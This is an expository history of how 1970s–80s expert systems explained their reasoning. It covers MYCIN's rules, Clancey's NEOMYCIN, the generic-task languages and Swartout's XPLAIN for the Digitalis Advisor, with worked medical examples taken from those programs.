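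Clancey therefore went back through the rules to work out what each condition was for. He set out the results in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), and a journal article followed in 1983. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that article, uses one rule to show what was missing.

### What lay behind the steroids rule

RULE543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If all four hold, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

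In a sample consultation, question 23 is whether J. Smith is a "compromised host", a patient whose defences against infection are weak. A user who types WHY three times sees three rules in turn. The answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, which will help determine whether Smith has received corticosteroids, which will help determine the organisms. Each step is accurate, but a student could get cause and effect backwards. Steroids suppress the immune system, which makes the patient a compromised host. The rules start with the general condition so that a "no" lets the program skip the narrower questions.

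Clancey names three kinds of knowledge that surround RULE543 and that MYCIN did not represent.

Strategy is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. Here the plan is to look for factors that widen the list of possible diagnoses. The plan contains no medical terms, so it could also apply to liver disease.

Structure is the set of categories that connects a general plan to particular rules. For example, steroids are among the medications that can compromise a patient, and the three organisms are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. With those categories, a program considering unusual causes could find RULE543. MYCIN had very few such categories. Its knowledge base did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

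Support is the reason the rule is correct. Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can infect the patient.

A second rule links a white blood cell count below 2.5 (thousand) to *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas* (0.5) and *Klebsiella* (0.5), the same three organisms as in the steroids rule. Too few white cells, a condition called leukopenia, also weakens the patient's defences and lets the body's own bacteria cause infection. MYCIN had no term for leukopenia and no link between the two rules, so it could print either one but could not show a student that both had the same explanation.

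### Why this question before that one?

MYCIN's engine works through a rule's conditions in the order the author wrote them. The order makes no logical difference, since "A and B" is true whenever "B and A" is, but it sets what MYCIN does next in a consultation. Because of the order in RULE543, MYCIN determines whether the infection is meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then turns to the condition about steroids.

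A doctor would recognise this as narrowing down from the general to the particular. Clancey listed the order in which the engine settles its main goals to show that the whole rule base follows such a plan. The engine establishes that there is an infection, then which kind, then whether any cultures are contaminated, whether the growth in them is significant, and which organism is present. It then determines whether the meningitis is bacterial and which bacteria the treatment should cover. RULE092, at the top, is a list of tasks written as a rule. Its conditions are to gather information about cultures, determine which organisms need treatment, and consider others on circumstantial evidence. Its conclusion is to determine the best therapy.

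The plan shaped every consultation, but it existed only as the order of the clauses. When a doctor asked why MYCIN was considering meningitis first, the program could print only the rule.

To find out what kind of meningitis a patient has, MYCIN collects every rule that draws a conclusion about it and tries them in numerical order. The rules are numbered in the order someone typed them in, and Clancey calls the order in which they are tried "fixed, but completely arbitrary". This is why MYCIN asks about alcoholism (RULE535) before steroids (RULE543). In one consultation, MYCIN asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infection in hospital, two diseases of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcohol and the spleen both bear on *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, but three questions about another organism came between them.

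Physicians group their questions around a suspected diagnosis, so a physician reading that list would look for a train of thought that wasn't there. Extra knowledge could have supplied a true explanation for the order of clauses, but any medical explanation for the order of rules would have been made up. The program needed a better way of reasoning before it could give a better explanation. The next section covers NEOMYCIN, Clancey's attempt to improve the reasoning.

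### The tetracycline rule

The rule that first puzzled Clancey was much shorter. It forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight (seven in some of Clancey's accounts). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

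MYCIN did not contain the chemical or social reasons for avoiding the drug in young children. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation, and this permanently discolours the teeth. Doctors avoid it because people do not want blackened teeth.

Knowing the reason for a rule matters most when a doctor ought to break it. An untreated infection might kill a child, which stained teeth will not do. If tetracycline is the only drug available, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can set it aside and knows what harm to expect. Without the reason, the doctor knows only that the drug is prohibited.

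Novel cases raise the same problem. *Coccidioides*, a cause of meningitis, normally infected people who had been in California's San Joaquin Valley. When cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, the explanation was that freak winds had carried the organism there. Someone who understands why the valley matters can see how the old account of the disease also covers those patients.

The same framework sorts the answers that physicians give when somebody asks them "why?":

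| Kind of knowledge | Steroids rule | Tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | Steroids suggest *E. coli* and two other organisms | No tetracycline for a young child |
| Strategy | Look for factors that widen the list of possible causes | Consider the reasons against each drug when choosing treatment |
| Structure | Steroids are one of the things that weaken a patient's defences | Age is one of several patient factors that count against a drug |
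| Support | Weakened defences let the body's own bacteria cause infection | The drug stains growing teeth, and people dislike stained teeth |

MYCIN's WHY command could supply only the top row.

### Four ways to justify a rule

Support varies from rule to rule. Clancey found four kinds of justification among MYCIN's rules:

- Identification rules classify something by its properties. RULE036, which takes a Gram-negative anaerobic rod to be bacteroides, is one.
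- Causal rules connect a cause with its effect, in either direction. In the steroids rule, an earlier problem makes a disease more likely. In others, a symptom points back to the disease.
- World fact rules draw on common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant, or that a young man may be a military recruit living in crowded quarters where disease spreads.
- Domain fact rules follow from medical definitions. If the gut absorbs a drug poorly and the patient took it by mouth, the patient has not had an adequate dose.

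Most kinds of rule can be explained by stating the property, fact or definition behind them. Causal rules are harder to explain. Most of MYCIN's causal rules described complications, where doctors know which condition leads to which but not exactly when or how. The certainty factor on such a rule might also reflect both how often the cause produces the effect and how dangerous it would be to overlook the diagnosis when choosing drugs. A doctor who read "0.4" in a trace could not separate the two.

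An explanation also has no natural place to stop. An account of the tetracycline rule can go on to the molecules involved in chelation and then to the theory of chemical bonds. According to Clancey, an explanation satisfies listeners when it reaches a pattern they already know. Most people are content to learn that the drug discolours teeth, because they already understand why a drug that causes an undesirable change in the body should be avoided.

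Clancey wrote a small program to try this on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated each rule's evidence as a step in the usual course of an infection, in which the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* commonly lives in the mouth and that blood can carry it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. The program shows that such explanations are possible, but he gives no results from students, so it is unclear how well they teach.

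### The same gap in the Digitalis Advisor

Swartout also found MYCIN's problem in the old Digitalis Advisor, which was not built from if-then rules, so the problem is not specific to such rules. *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) describes that program's explanation routines.

One explanation concerned a patient with myxedema, a severe lack of thyroid hormone. The program reported that it had asked about the condition and that the user had confirmed it. It then listed four actions:

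1. It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
2. It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions".
3. It set the "factor of reduction" due to myxedema to 0.67.
4. It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

Three of these are record-keeping, which lets the computer later retrieve its reason for a change. A physician would do the equivalent without thinking. Only the factor of 0.67 affects the patient, and nothing else hints that the dose will be smaller. Swartout points out that the explanation never plainly mentions a cut in the dose, and it gives no reason for one.

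Explaining a more general procedure did not help. The explanation of "check sensitivities" listed seven steps (calcium, potassium, thyroid function and so on) but left out what the program would do if it found a sensitivity. The detailed explanation had too much in it, the general one had too little, and neither included the medical reasoning that would have connected them, because the code ran without it. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why it calls for baking powder.

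The thyroid example was also medically doubtful. Swartout notes that thyroid function should not count as a sensitivity in its own right, since it tends to affect the dose by slowing the kidneys' removal of the drug rather than by making the heart more sensitive. The explanation accurately described code that had put the condition in the wrong category, but it gave no reason that a physician could have disputed.

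### Writing the reasons in by hand

The obvious fix is canned text, where an expert types in a reason for each rule. MYCIN's builders had tried this, and *Additional Knowledge Structures* describes a "Justification" slot for the author's comments, along with places for references, the author's name and the date.

RULE578 links serious burns to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in patients with bacterial meningitis when the laboratory stain shows no organisms. According to a version of its justification that names Victor Yu as the rule's author, a burn is sterile at first, Gram-positive organisms then settle on it, Gram-negative ones dominate by the third day, and by the fifth they have invaded the tissue beneath. A student would learn much more from this justification than from the rule.

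The engine, however, could not use the passage. The passage implies that the age of the burn matters, but the rule has no condition about time and gives the same 0.5 to a burn from this morning as to one from last week. The program could not detect this mismatch because it could not interpret the text it stored.

Swartout's list of the faults of canned text also starts with the fact that programmers can change the code and forget the text, or the reverse, so nobody can be sure that the two agree. Programmers must also foresee every question and write every answer, which is almost impossible for a large system. And since the program has no model of what its sentences mean, it cannot draw an analogy between two answers or shorten an answer for a user who has already heard half of it. Canned text is fine for an error message, such as one saying that the patient is too young for the program.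 It can also give the medical reasons that a trace leaves out, but nothing ensures that those reasons match what the program does.

### Was the trace good enough for its purpose?

Trace explanations do have that tie to the code, which is the best argument for them. Swartout grants that an explanation translated from the code cannot diverge from it, and that the method is simple and adds little work for the programmer if the program is clearly structured. But this guarantees only that the explanation matches what the program did, and the myxedema explanation matched it completely. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, distinguishes describing a program's actions from justifying them, which means showing that they are reasonable by the principles of the field. A trace can describe the actions perfectly and contain no justification for them. A designer would want justifications tied to the code just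 as securely, and XPLAIN was Swartout's attempt to provide them.

Traces help the people who maintain the rules, as in Davis's hunt for the missing rule, but not when someone has to decide whether a rule is wrong. RULE500 is a table that turns the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into certainty factors for viral, bacterial, fungal and tubercular meningitis, with a separate set of numbers for each of five ranges. The expert's summary was that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests one of the others, because infection of the membranes stimulates the production of protein. A trace would print the table but not this summary, which a physician new to MYCIN would need to change one number in the table.

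Reorganising MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took Clancey many hours of consultation with the experts who wrote them, because nobody had recorded what the clauses were for. Over time, the term "significance" had also come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program's advice did not suffer, but the rules became harder to understand and change.

MYCIN's builders defended the omissions as deliberate. They knew that many rules skipped from A to E, and they left out B, C and D wherever the detail would neither improve the treatment nor make the program clearer to clinicians. Doctors, they argued, prescribe a diuretic such as furosemide for fluid retention and consider how it works only if the patient fails to respond. Filling in the steps would have taken a long time and, in their view, was unnecessary for good advice, though they accepted that tutoring needs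 more detail.

Clancey concedes much of this. MYCIN performed well without the missing knowledge, and its uniform rules let the group build and test it quickly when little was known about such programs. He also doubts that a causal model would make a good diagnostician, since doctors usually cannot observe the steps of an infection and often deduce how an organism got in from the diagnosis itself. But the furosemide example also supports including mechanisms. Doctors turn to a consultant when the routine has failed or they are unsure, and by the builders' account that is when they start thinking about mechanisms. The people who asked Swartout for reasons in 1979 included both fellows and students.

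### When the experts have no reasons to give

The hardest objection came from Clancey's interviews with physicians. When he asked them to justify rules that they believed and followed, very often they could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The interviews suggest that many rules had no conscious reasoning behind them, whereas Swartout's account assumes that the programmer knew the reason and left it out of the code. Experts may have learned these rules as shortcuts, with an incomplete causal model behind them or none at all.

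If experts manage without the reasons, a student might too. Clancey replies that a reason makes a rule easier to remember, even when the reason is false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid. His stronger reply is the tetracycline case, where knowing the reason helps someone judge when to break the rule, and for that the reason must be true.

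So people usually construct a justification after they have adopted a rule. Clancey had originally thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. In the 1993 notes, he calls it a design rationale, an account of why people built the model this way, and adds that people can construct any number of rationales for or against the same rule as circumstances change. A useful one should cite what was wrong with the previous version in practice. He also criticizes his earlier label for a printout of the rules, "What Mycin Knows", and thinks it should have described the rules as the group's representations of what three named doctors knew.

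He still thinks that the framework's division into strategy, structure and support is sound. He mainly regrets calling strategy independent of the subject when he meant that it was general across subjects. Some reasons are still better than others under the new view, since a rationale can get a fact wrong, such as whether tetracycline stains growing teeth. But chemistry cannot settle how much stained teeth should count against the drug, or why the age limit should be eight and not seven.

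In the notes, Clancey also faults the group for treating knowledge as something to be transferred from expert to program and then from program to student. He writes that if he had seen this in 1975, he would have started by taking the original MYCIN to the medical school, showing students the cases it handled well, and challenging them to find clinic patients it failed on and explain why.

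## How did programs explain their strategy?

MYCIN followed a plan that it could not explain, so Clancey set out to write the plan down in NEOMYCIN, a version of MYCIN reorganised for teaching. According to Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN*, the new program stored four things separately: a diagnostic strategy that did not depend on the subject, the structure of the problem, causal rules, and facts about the world.

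NEOMYCIN also reasons differently from MYCIN. It keeps a working list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call the differential, and uses it to decide what to ask next. It includes diseases that could be mistaken for the ones MYCIN covered, because a student has to learn when to suspect a particular infection.

All this was meant to produce strategic explanations, which tell the user which general plan led to a step. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example. A program could explain that it is asking whether a patient takes any medication to find out whether she takes penicillin. It could also add that it asks a general question before a specific one when possible. Only the longer explanation contains a principle that a student could use on another patient.

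### Trace, strategy and cause

By 1991 there were enough explanation programs to sort into kinds. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) identifies three kinds and illustrates them with a car-repair program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine.

| Kind of explanation | What the program could answer | Extra knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The user reported a spluttering engine, and that can mean a faulty filter | None beyond the rules |
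| Strategic | There are three subsystems to check, and the symptoms pointed to the fuel system first | How the program orders its tasks |
| Deep | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor | A causal model of engines |

Deep explanations are justifications, and Swartout's XPLAIN produced them from stored principles of the field. A strategic explanation can be good without a justification, since a mechanic may want to know only why the program considered the fuel system before the ignition.

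A strategic explanation can be accurate but worthless. In Southwick's example from formal logic, the strategic explanation for why a program used a particular rule is that it selects rules from left to right. Explaining that MYCIN followed the numerical order of its rules would have been no better. NEOMYCIN therefore needed a plan that a physician would recognise as a sensible way to work.

### Tasks and metarules

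NEOMYCIN's plan is made of tasks and metarules. A task is a goal for the reasoning itself, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding. A metarule is an if-then rule that gives one way of carrying out a task. Its condition searches the medical knowledge, or the record of the consultation so far, for something with a certain property. Its action asks the user a question, applies medical rules or starts another task.

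The 1983 program had 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentioned medicine. A metarule referred to "the current focus", for example, and the medical knowledge base supplied "tuberculosis". The task of making a diagnosis included identifying the problem and collecting information. Lower-level tasks included grouping the possible diagnoses, refining them and asking general questions. For some tasks, the program went through the metarules once in order. For others, the metarules were alternatives, and the program tried them in order of preference until it had achieved the task.

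Davis had already used metarules at Stanford to refine the choice of medical rules to apply. NEOMYCIN's metarules also choose between whole lines of reasoning, so together they make up a strategy for diagnosis.

Clancey (1983), in *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design*, argues that separating the strategy from the medical facts is useful for more than teaching. A badly designed knowledge base can be "as cryptic as an arbitrary program" and as hard to maintain. The separation makes the design easier to see and explain, and it gives builders a framework for related problems in other fields. Hasling and colleagues (1983) wrote only that the strategy "might be ported" to other fields, and all their development work had been in medicine.

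### Why ask how bad the headache is?

In Hasling and colleagues' sample consultation, the patient is Mary, aged 42, who has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how long the headache has lasted (ten days) and then how severe it is on a scale from 0 to 4. The user types WHY, and the program builds the answer in three steps:

1. It finds the metarule that led to the question. In plain words, if the program can ask for a fact that characterises the recent finding it is considering, it should find out that fact.
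2. It prints the task that the metarule belongs to, which is to characterise the new data and develop the differential.
3. It prints the metarule's condition with the details of this case filled in: "Headache severity is a characterizing feature of headache."

WHY therefore gives the condition that let a metarule fire, and HOW gives the action that the metarule then took.

The user next types ABSTRACT. The program prints the same task but states the condition in general terms, referring to "headache severity" as a datum it can request and to "headache" as the recent finding under consideration. NEOMYCIN normally gives the concrete version, but the abstract one is always available. A student who reads both can see that the question about severity follows a general strategy of finding out more about a new symptom before trying to explain it.

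If the user types WHY again, the explanation moves up the plan. The program is characterising the data to consider recent findings thoroughly, and the headache is a new finding that it must characterise before using it in the diagnosis. It is considering recent findings because it is still gathering the chief complaint and major problems, which it does because "the user must state the problem."

The user cannot learn from any of the answers what a severe headache would suggest that a mild one would not. A physician already knows this and can judge whether it is a sensible time to ask about severity, but a beginner learns only that severity matters.

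### One task, two answers

The same task can serve many purposes in one consultation, and this is where the separation of plan and medicine pays off. Two of the questions to Mary's doctor came from the task of testing a hypothesis:

| | Question 4 | Question 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact requested | Fever | A history of granulomas (small clumps of immune cells) in a biopsy |
| Task in the answer to WHY | Decide whether Mary has an infection | Decide whether Mary has tuberculosis |
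| Condition in the answer | Fever is strongly associated with infection | Such a history makes tuberculosis more likely |

The program stores the task once, with a blank for the hypothesis. The conditions differ because different metarules fired. One metarule looks for a fact so closely tied to the hypothesis that the fact "triggers" it, while the other requires only moderate evidence.

NEOMYCIN fills the blanks from an audit trail, which records the plan just as MYCIN's history tree recorded the rules. When a task starts, the program stores the hypothesis being considered and the metarule that called the task. When a metarule succeeds, the program stores the details the metarule used and any question and answer that followed. By question 14, the program had tested five hypotheses: infection, meningitis, virus, chronic meningitis and tuberculosis.

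Questions 11 to 14 all tested the hypothesis of tuberculosis. They covered risk factors for the disease, signs of damage in a particular part of the nervous system, weakened defences and the biopsy. Unlike MYCIN, the program could explain why it asked its questions in this order.

The answers to HOW were less successful. At question 14, the user asked how the program was deciding whether Mary had tuberculosis. The program listed the rules it had applied, the one it was applying and what it would do next. Four of the eight lines repeat that the program gives thorough consideration to recent findings, because it does so after every rule. The list also leaves out what each rule contributed, so the user had to ask separately for the evidence behind the hypothesis.

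When asked HOW about a task higher in the plan, the program gave an answer closer to a doctor's summary. It answered that by question 17 it had formed a general idea of the problem, refined it through specific questions, and was now looking into Mary's medical history to complete the picture.

The wording also depended on the user's background. Users said at the start whether they were experts in the subject or in the system. A computer scientist would read that fever "triggers" infection, while a physician would read that the two are strongly associated.

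### The same steps in MYCIN and NEOMYCIN

Hasling and colleagues deliberately kept the form of MYCIN's explanations, so the two programs can be compared step by step.

| Step | MYCIN | NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| What the program pursues | A goal, such as the identity of an organism | A task, such as testing a hypothesis |
| How the next one arises | A rule's condition needs a fact, which becomes a new goal | A metarule's condition holds, and its action starts a new task |
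| Answer to WHY | The rule that needs the fact | The task above, and the condition that let its metarule fire |
| Answer to HOW | The rules that reach a conclusion about the goal | The metarules that carry out the task |

As the second row shows, MYCIN reasons backwards from what a rule needs, while NEOMYCIN moves forwards from what a metarule has found. The builders could have rewritten the metarules in MYCIN's form, with finishing the smaller tasks as a condition and finishing the larger task as the conclusion. But then every metarule for a given task would have had the same conclusion, and starting a task is a different kind of operation from looking up a fact.

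When MYCIN asks whether Mary lives in crowded conditions, a user who asks WHY is shown RULE533. Under this rule, because Mary has bacterial meningitis and the stain showed no organisms, crowding would be weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*. A second WHY brings up RULE092, which lists MYCIN's jobs for the whole consultation. The first answer concerns one organism and the second the whole consultation, and neither explains how the program is going about the diagnosis.

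When NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has been in hospital recently, the user can ask WHY to find out which stage of the diagnosis the program has reached. Here, it is completing the medical history and still has general questions to ask. The user learns less about bacteria and more about how to take a history. This explanation and the medical evidence don't replace each other, and NEOMYCIN also lets users ask for the evidence.

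### What the plan left unexplained

Building the explanation program, which was mainly Hasling's work for a master's degree, exposed gaps in NEOMYCIN. Some steps in the reasoning happened outside the tasks, inside ordinary functions or through medical rules that called one another. The program could not explain these steps properly because they had no place in the plan. Hasling and colleagues concluded that if tasks and metarules are to control a program, they must control all of it. They then rewrote two functions inherited from MYCIN, one for acquiring new data and one for applying rules, as tasks and metarules.

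This made the explanations more accurate, but some of the new detail was of little use. A complete answer to WHY might now explain that the program was asking the user because its rules had not settled the matter, a step that MYCIN's explanations had skipped. Hasling and colleagues found this uninformative for most users and thought the answer should move on to the higher tasks. So a designer has to represent every step and then decide which ones to leave out, and NEOMYCIN did not yet have rules for choosing them for a particular user.

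Another limit found in the trials was that users had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate a strategic explanation. The paper gives no figures or description of the trials, so this finding is only an impression, though the headache example makes it easy to believe. This is a problem for a teaching program, because the people who most need a strategy know the least medicine.

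The metarules also had no justifications. NEOMYCIN could explain that it was testing a hypothesis using facts strongly associated with it, but not why that is a good way to test one. Nor could it explain why a task's metarules came in a particular order, although the order expressed a preference when the metarules were alternatives. The order of conditions in MYCIN's rules had hidden a strategy, and the order of NEOMYCIN's metarules hid some of its strategy in the same way. Hasling and colleagues listed both problems as future work, along with explaining why a metarule had failed.

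### Building the strategy into the language

Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson (1989), at Ohio State University, took a more general approach. In *Explaining control strategies in problem solving*, they argue that most expert systems express their knowledge at too low a level for good explanations. Their example is R1, a program for configuring computer systems. R1 carries out a sequence of design steps, but its programmers wrote it as if-then rules, so anyone reading the code sees only the rules.

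Their alternative is the generic task, a common type of problem solving defined by its inputs and outputs, the knowledge it needs and the kind of inference that suits it. The group had identified six. In hierarchical classification, for example, the program works down a tree of categories. If it establishes a category, it tries the subcategories, and if it rejects one, it drops everything beneath it. In routine design, the program picks a ready-made plan for each part of an object and tries another if the plan fails.

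Each generic task has its own programming language with the strategy built in. Chandrasekaran's *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems* likens these languages to high-level programming languages and ordinary rules to assembly code. A program written in such a language leaves a trace that is already in terms of establishing, rejecting, selecting and redesigning, so nobody has to add a separate account of the strategy to explain it.

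*Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran 1990) reprints the article with several sample dialogues. In one, a medical program asks about exposure to anaesthetics and, when asked why, says it is trying to establish hepatitis. Asked why again, it explains that it has already established liver disease, that hepatitis is a subcategory, and that rejecting hepatitis would let it reject all the types of hepatitis too. Unlike NEOMYCIN's answers about Mary, this one gives a reason for the strategy. But the dialogues were written as illustrations, and no program produced them.

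The Mission Planning Assistant planned air attacks using a language for routine design. It contained about 200 small units with fixed roles. Some were each responsible for one part of the mission, and others, called sponsors, rated how well a particular plan suited the circumstances. Users could ask how the program had decided on any item in the final plan.

One of its explanations concerns a plan to use A-10 aircraft. The weather was good, so the conditions were perfect, but there were surface-to-air missiles, so the threat was unsuitable and the sponsor ruled the plan out. The only strategic part is the opening phrase, which places the decision within the job of selecting an aircraft. To learn more, the user had to ask about the unit that had called on the sponsor. The rest is a trace of data matched against rules, and according to the article, the program had no explicit representation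 of its strategy. The demonstration shows that an explanation can include its context with little extra work, but it is much weaker evidence that the method can produce dialogues like the one about hepatitis.

The two approaches suit different builders. A builder can inspect NEOMYCIN's strategy and change it one metarule at a time, but it is a strategy for diagnosis. Generic tasks cover design as well as diagnosis, but only for problems that fit the types the group had analysed.

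Even when generic tasks suited a problem, they could leave part of the explanation missing. The Ohio State group's RED program, which identified antibodies for a hospital blood bank, combined four generic tasks. Its builders could have made it explain each one, but a user would want to know whether the answer was a good diagnosis, and no single generic task has that as its goal. Tanner later studied the problem in a doctoral dissertation on justifying diagnostic conclusions.

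### A cheaper version

Southwick had tried a much simpler approach in 1987, dividing the knowledge base into topics and having the program announce each one as the consultation reached it. A welfare benefits program would announce that it was trying to show that John was unemployed, ask whether he had a job and was available for work, and report that the topic had succeeded. It would then move on to whether he was eligible for benefit and list the two ways to qualify.

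The program's announcements let users follow the whole process without having to know what to ask. They showed how the program's questions, which might otherwise have seemed unrelated, were connected. Users could see where the program was in its plan, but not why the steps came in that order.

Most commercial products lacked even this. Southwick explains that shells had to be general, and that their designers had not provided a way to collect the extra knowledge that advanced explanations require. KEE, a shell from IntelliCorp, offered the basic HOW and WHY explanations with sophisticated graphics. More than a decade later, Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, judged that most expert systems of their day explained themselves even less well than MYCIN.

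## How did XPLAIN and EES justify their advice?

NEOMYCIN could explain its plan for a diagnosis, but its builders had given it no reasons for the plan. The Digitalis Advisor lacked the medical facts that justified each change of dose, because its code could run without them. In XPLAIN, which Swartout built to fill this gap, a program wrote the advisor from general medical knowledge and recorded how each step followed from that knowledge.

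Other researchers had already worked on automatic programming, in which a computer writes code from a description of what the code should achieve, but using it to produce explanations was new. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, developed the approach at MIT under Peter Szolovits, and XPLAIN then rewrote major portions of the Digitalis Advisor.

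### What XPLAIN started from

Swartout divides XPLAIN into five parts:

- The domain model holds facts about the field, chiefly about what causes what.
- The domain principles are general methods for getting something done, such as prescribing a drug safely.
- The Writer is the automatic programmer. It combines the principles with the facts to produce the advisor.
- The refinement structure is the record that the Writer leaves behind, a tree running from the most general goal down to single operations.
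- The English generator draws on the tree, the facts and the principles to answer questions.

Swartout compares the domain model and the principles to the two halves of medical school. Students spend two years in class learning facts, which describe how the body behaves but not what a doctor should do. They then spend two years learning procedures by watching experienced doctors.

The Writer begins with the goal "Administer Digitalis" and refines it by replacing it with more specific goals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity, that is, to work out beforehand whether a patient is likely to react badly to the drug. The Writer refines each new goal until it reaches operations built into the system, such as multiplying two numbers. Together, those operations make up the finished advisor.

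The Writer does all this once, before any doctor uses the program, whereas NEOMYCIN's metarules chose each step during the consultation. XPLAIN keeps the resulting tree to answer the doctor's questions. This tree, called the refinement structure, is XPLAIN's design record, meaning a stored account of how a program's specific steps follow from general principles.

### One principle, two checks

Digitalis can increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts other than the normal pacemaker to set the rhythm. Several pacemakers working at once make dangerous rhythms more likely, including ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. A simplified part of the domain model contains these links:

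- More digitalis increases automaticity.
- High calcium in the blood increases automaticity.
- Low potassium in the blood increases automaticity.
- Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation.
- More digitalis also slows the heart's electrical conduction, which can make the heartbeat too slow.

The principle that applies here is common sense. If something about the patient makes a drug's harmful effects worse, give less of the drug. In XPLAIN, this principle has a goal, which is to anticipate drug toxicity, and two further parts. The domain rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model. The prototype method is an outline of what to do about each match. The Writer uses them as follows:

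1. It needs to anticipate digitalis toxicity, so it selects the principle for anticipating drug toxicity and fills in "digitalis" for "drug".
2. It takes the pattern from the domain rationale, in which some finding and an increased level of the drug both lead to the same dangerous change.
3. It searches the domain model for that pattern. Extra digitalis can lead to ventricular fibrillation by way of automaticity, and so can high calcium and low potassium. That gives two matches.
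4. It makes a copy of the prototype method for each match. The method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise to maintain it. One copy now refers to high calcium and the other to low potassium.
5. It places both copies in the tree under the goal of anticipating toxicity. They contain new goals, such as determining whether calcium is high, and the Writer refines those next.

The old Digitalis Advisor needed a separate hand-written procedure for each of these conditions. XPLAIN used a single hand-written principle, which produced a third check when the domain model also included damage to the heart muscle.

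The pattern alone would allow some matches that make no sense. Extra digitalis, for example, fits the pattern because it leads to the same danger as itself, so one test excludes the drug. Another test accepts each finding only once, even if it leads to several dangers. A further test requires the finding and the drug together to be at least as harmful as the sum of their separate effects.

### Two findings in one patient

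A patient may have both high calcium and low potassium. Depending on the medicine, a single reduction might cover both, or the patient might need two. The Writer treats this as another goal to refine, and it has a principle that runs the checks one after another and passes the dose from each to the next. The principle applies only under certain conditions:

- Neither finding may cause the other, or the program would reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem.
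- Having both findings must be worse than having one.
- Each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below one. Repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

The Writer checks the first two against the domain model, then follows the last one when it chooses how to carry out the reductions. In one of Swartout's examples, a patient's calcium is 13 and the threshold is 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. If low potassium had the same multiplier, a patient with both high calcium and low potassium would get 0.16.

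These conditions exposed a mistake in the old Advisor, which had counted myxedema as a sensitivity. Swartout's group noticed the mistake only when they had to state the medical reason in a form that the Writer could use, and saw that myxedema's effect did not add to the others in the required way. They then went back to the medical literature and concluded that myxedema belonged in the calculation of how fast the body gets rid of digitalis.

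### Where each part of an answer comes from

When the finished advisor asks for a patient's potassium level, the doctor can type "why?" and get a short paragraph in reply. The advisor then asks for the calcium level, and the doctor can ask again. Each sentence in the answers comes from a particular structure:

| Part of the answer | Potassium | Calcium | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity | The same | The goal above this step in the refinement structure |
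| Medical reason | Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and more digitalis increases automaticity too | High calcium also increases automaticity | The domain rationale, with the facts it matched in the domain model |
| Action | If potassium is low, the system reduces the dose | As with potassium, if calcium is high, the system reduces the dose | The prototype method, with this finding filled in |

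The old Advisor's reply to the calcium question had only the top row.

The calcium answer is shorter because XPLAIN keeps track of what it has already explained. It leaves out the link to fibrillation and the effect of digitalis, and mentions the similarity with potassium.

Swartout acknowledges that the generator's routines did not differ greatly from those of the old Advisor, and credits the improvement in explanations mainly to the refinement structure. If so, a designer who wants better explanations should work first on what the program stores, then on its prose.

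XPLAIN could also leave out the record-keeping steps that had cluttered the old explanation of myxedema. A builder could attach a label, called a viewpoint, to any step in a prototype method, and the generator would skip steps whose labels did not suit the audience. A doctor would not see how the program stores a yes or no as 1 or 0, but someone maintaining the program could. Every copy of a method inherited its labels, so the builder had to mark each step only once. XPLAIN could not choose the right viewpoint for a given user, a problem Swartout left open.

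### Explaining a method as well as a step

XPLAIN also improved on the old Advisor's bare list of seven sensitivity checks by describing the principle from which the Writer produced the code. Its explanation, paraphrased, is that the system looks for findings that cause the same dangerous change as extra digitalis, and reduces the dose if the patient has one. It then lists the findings, which are high calcium, low potassium and damaged heart muscle. A doctor learns from this what a "sensitivity" is, and could apply the idea to a finding that is not on the list.

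Swartout describes this level of detail as one that ordinary programming "compiled out".

XPLAIN could also check for signs of poisoning after the patient had taken the drug. Cardiologists told Swartout's group that they sorted these signs into highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific. The new task required additions to XPLAIN's domain model and some new principles, but no change to the Writer's procedure. One principle, with a blank for the degree of specificity, produced the steps for all three classes.

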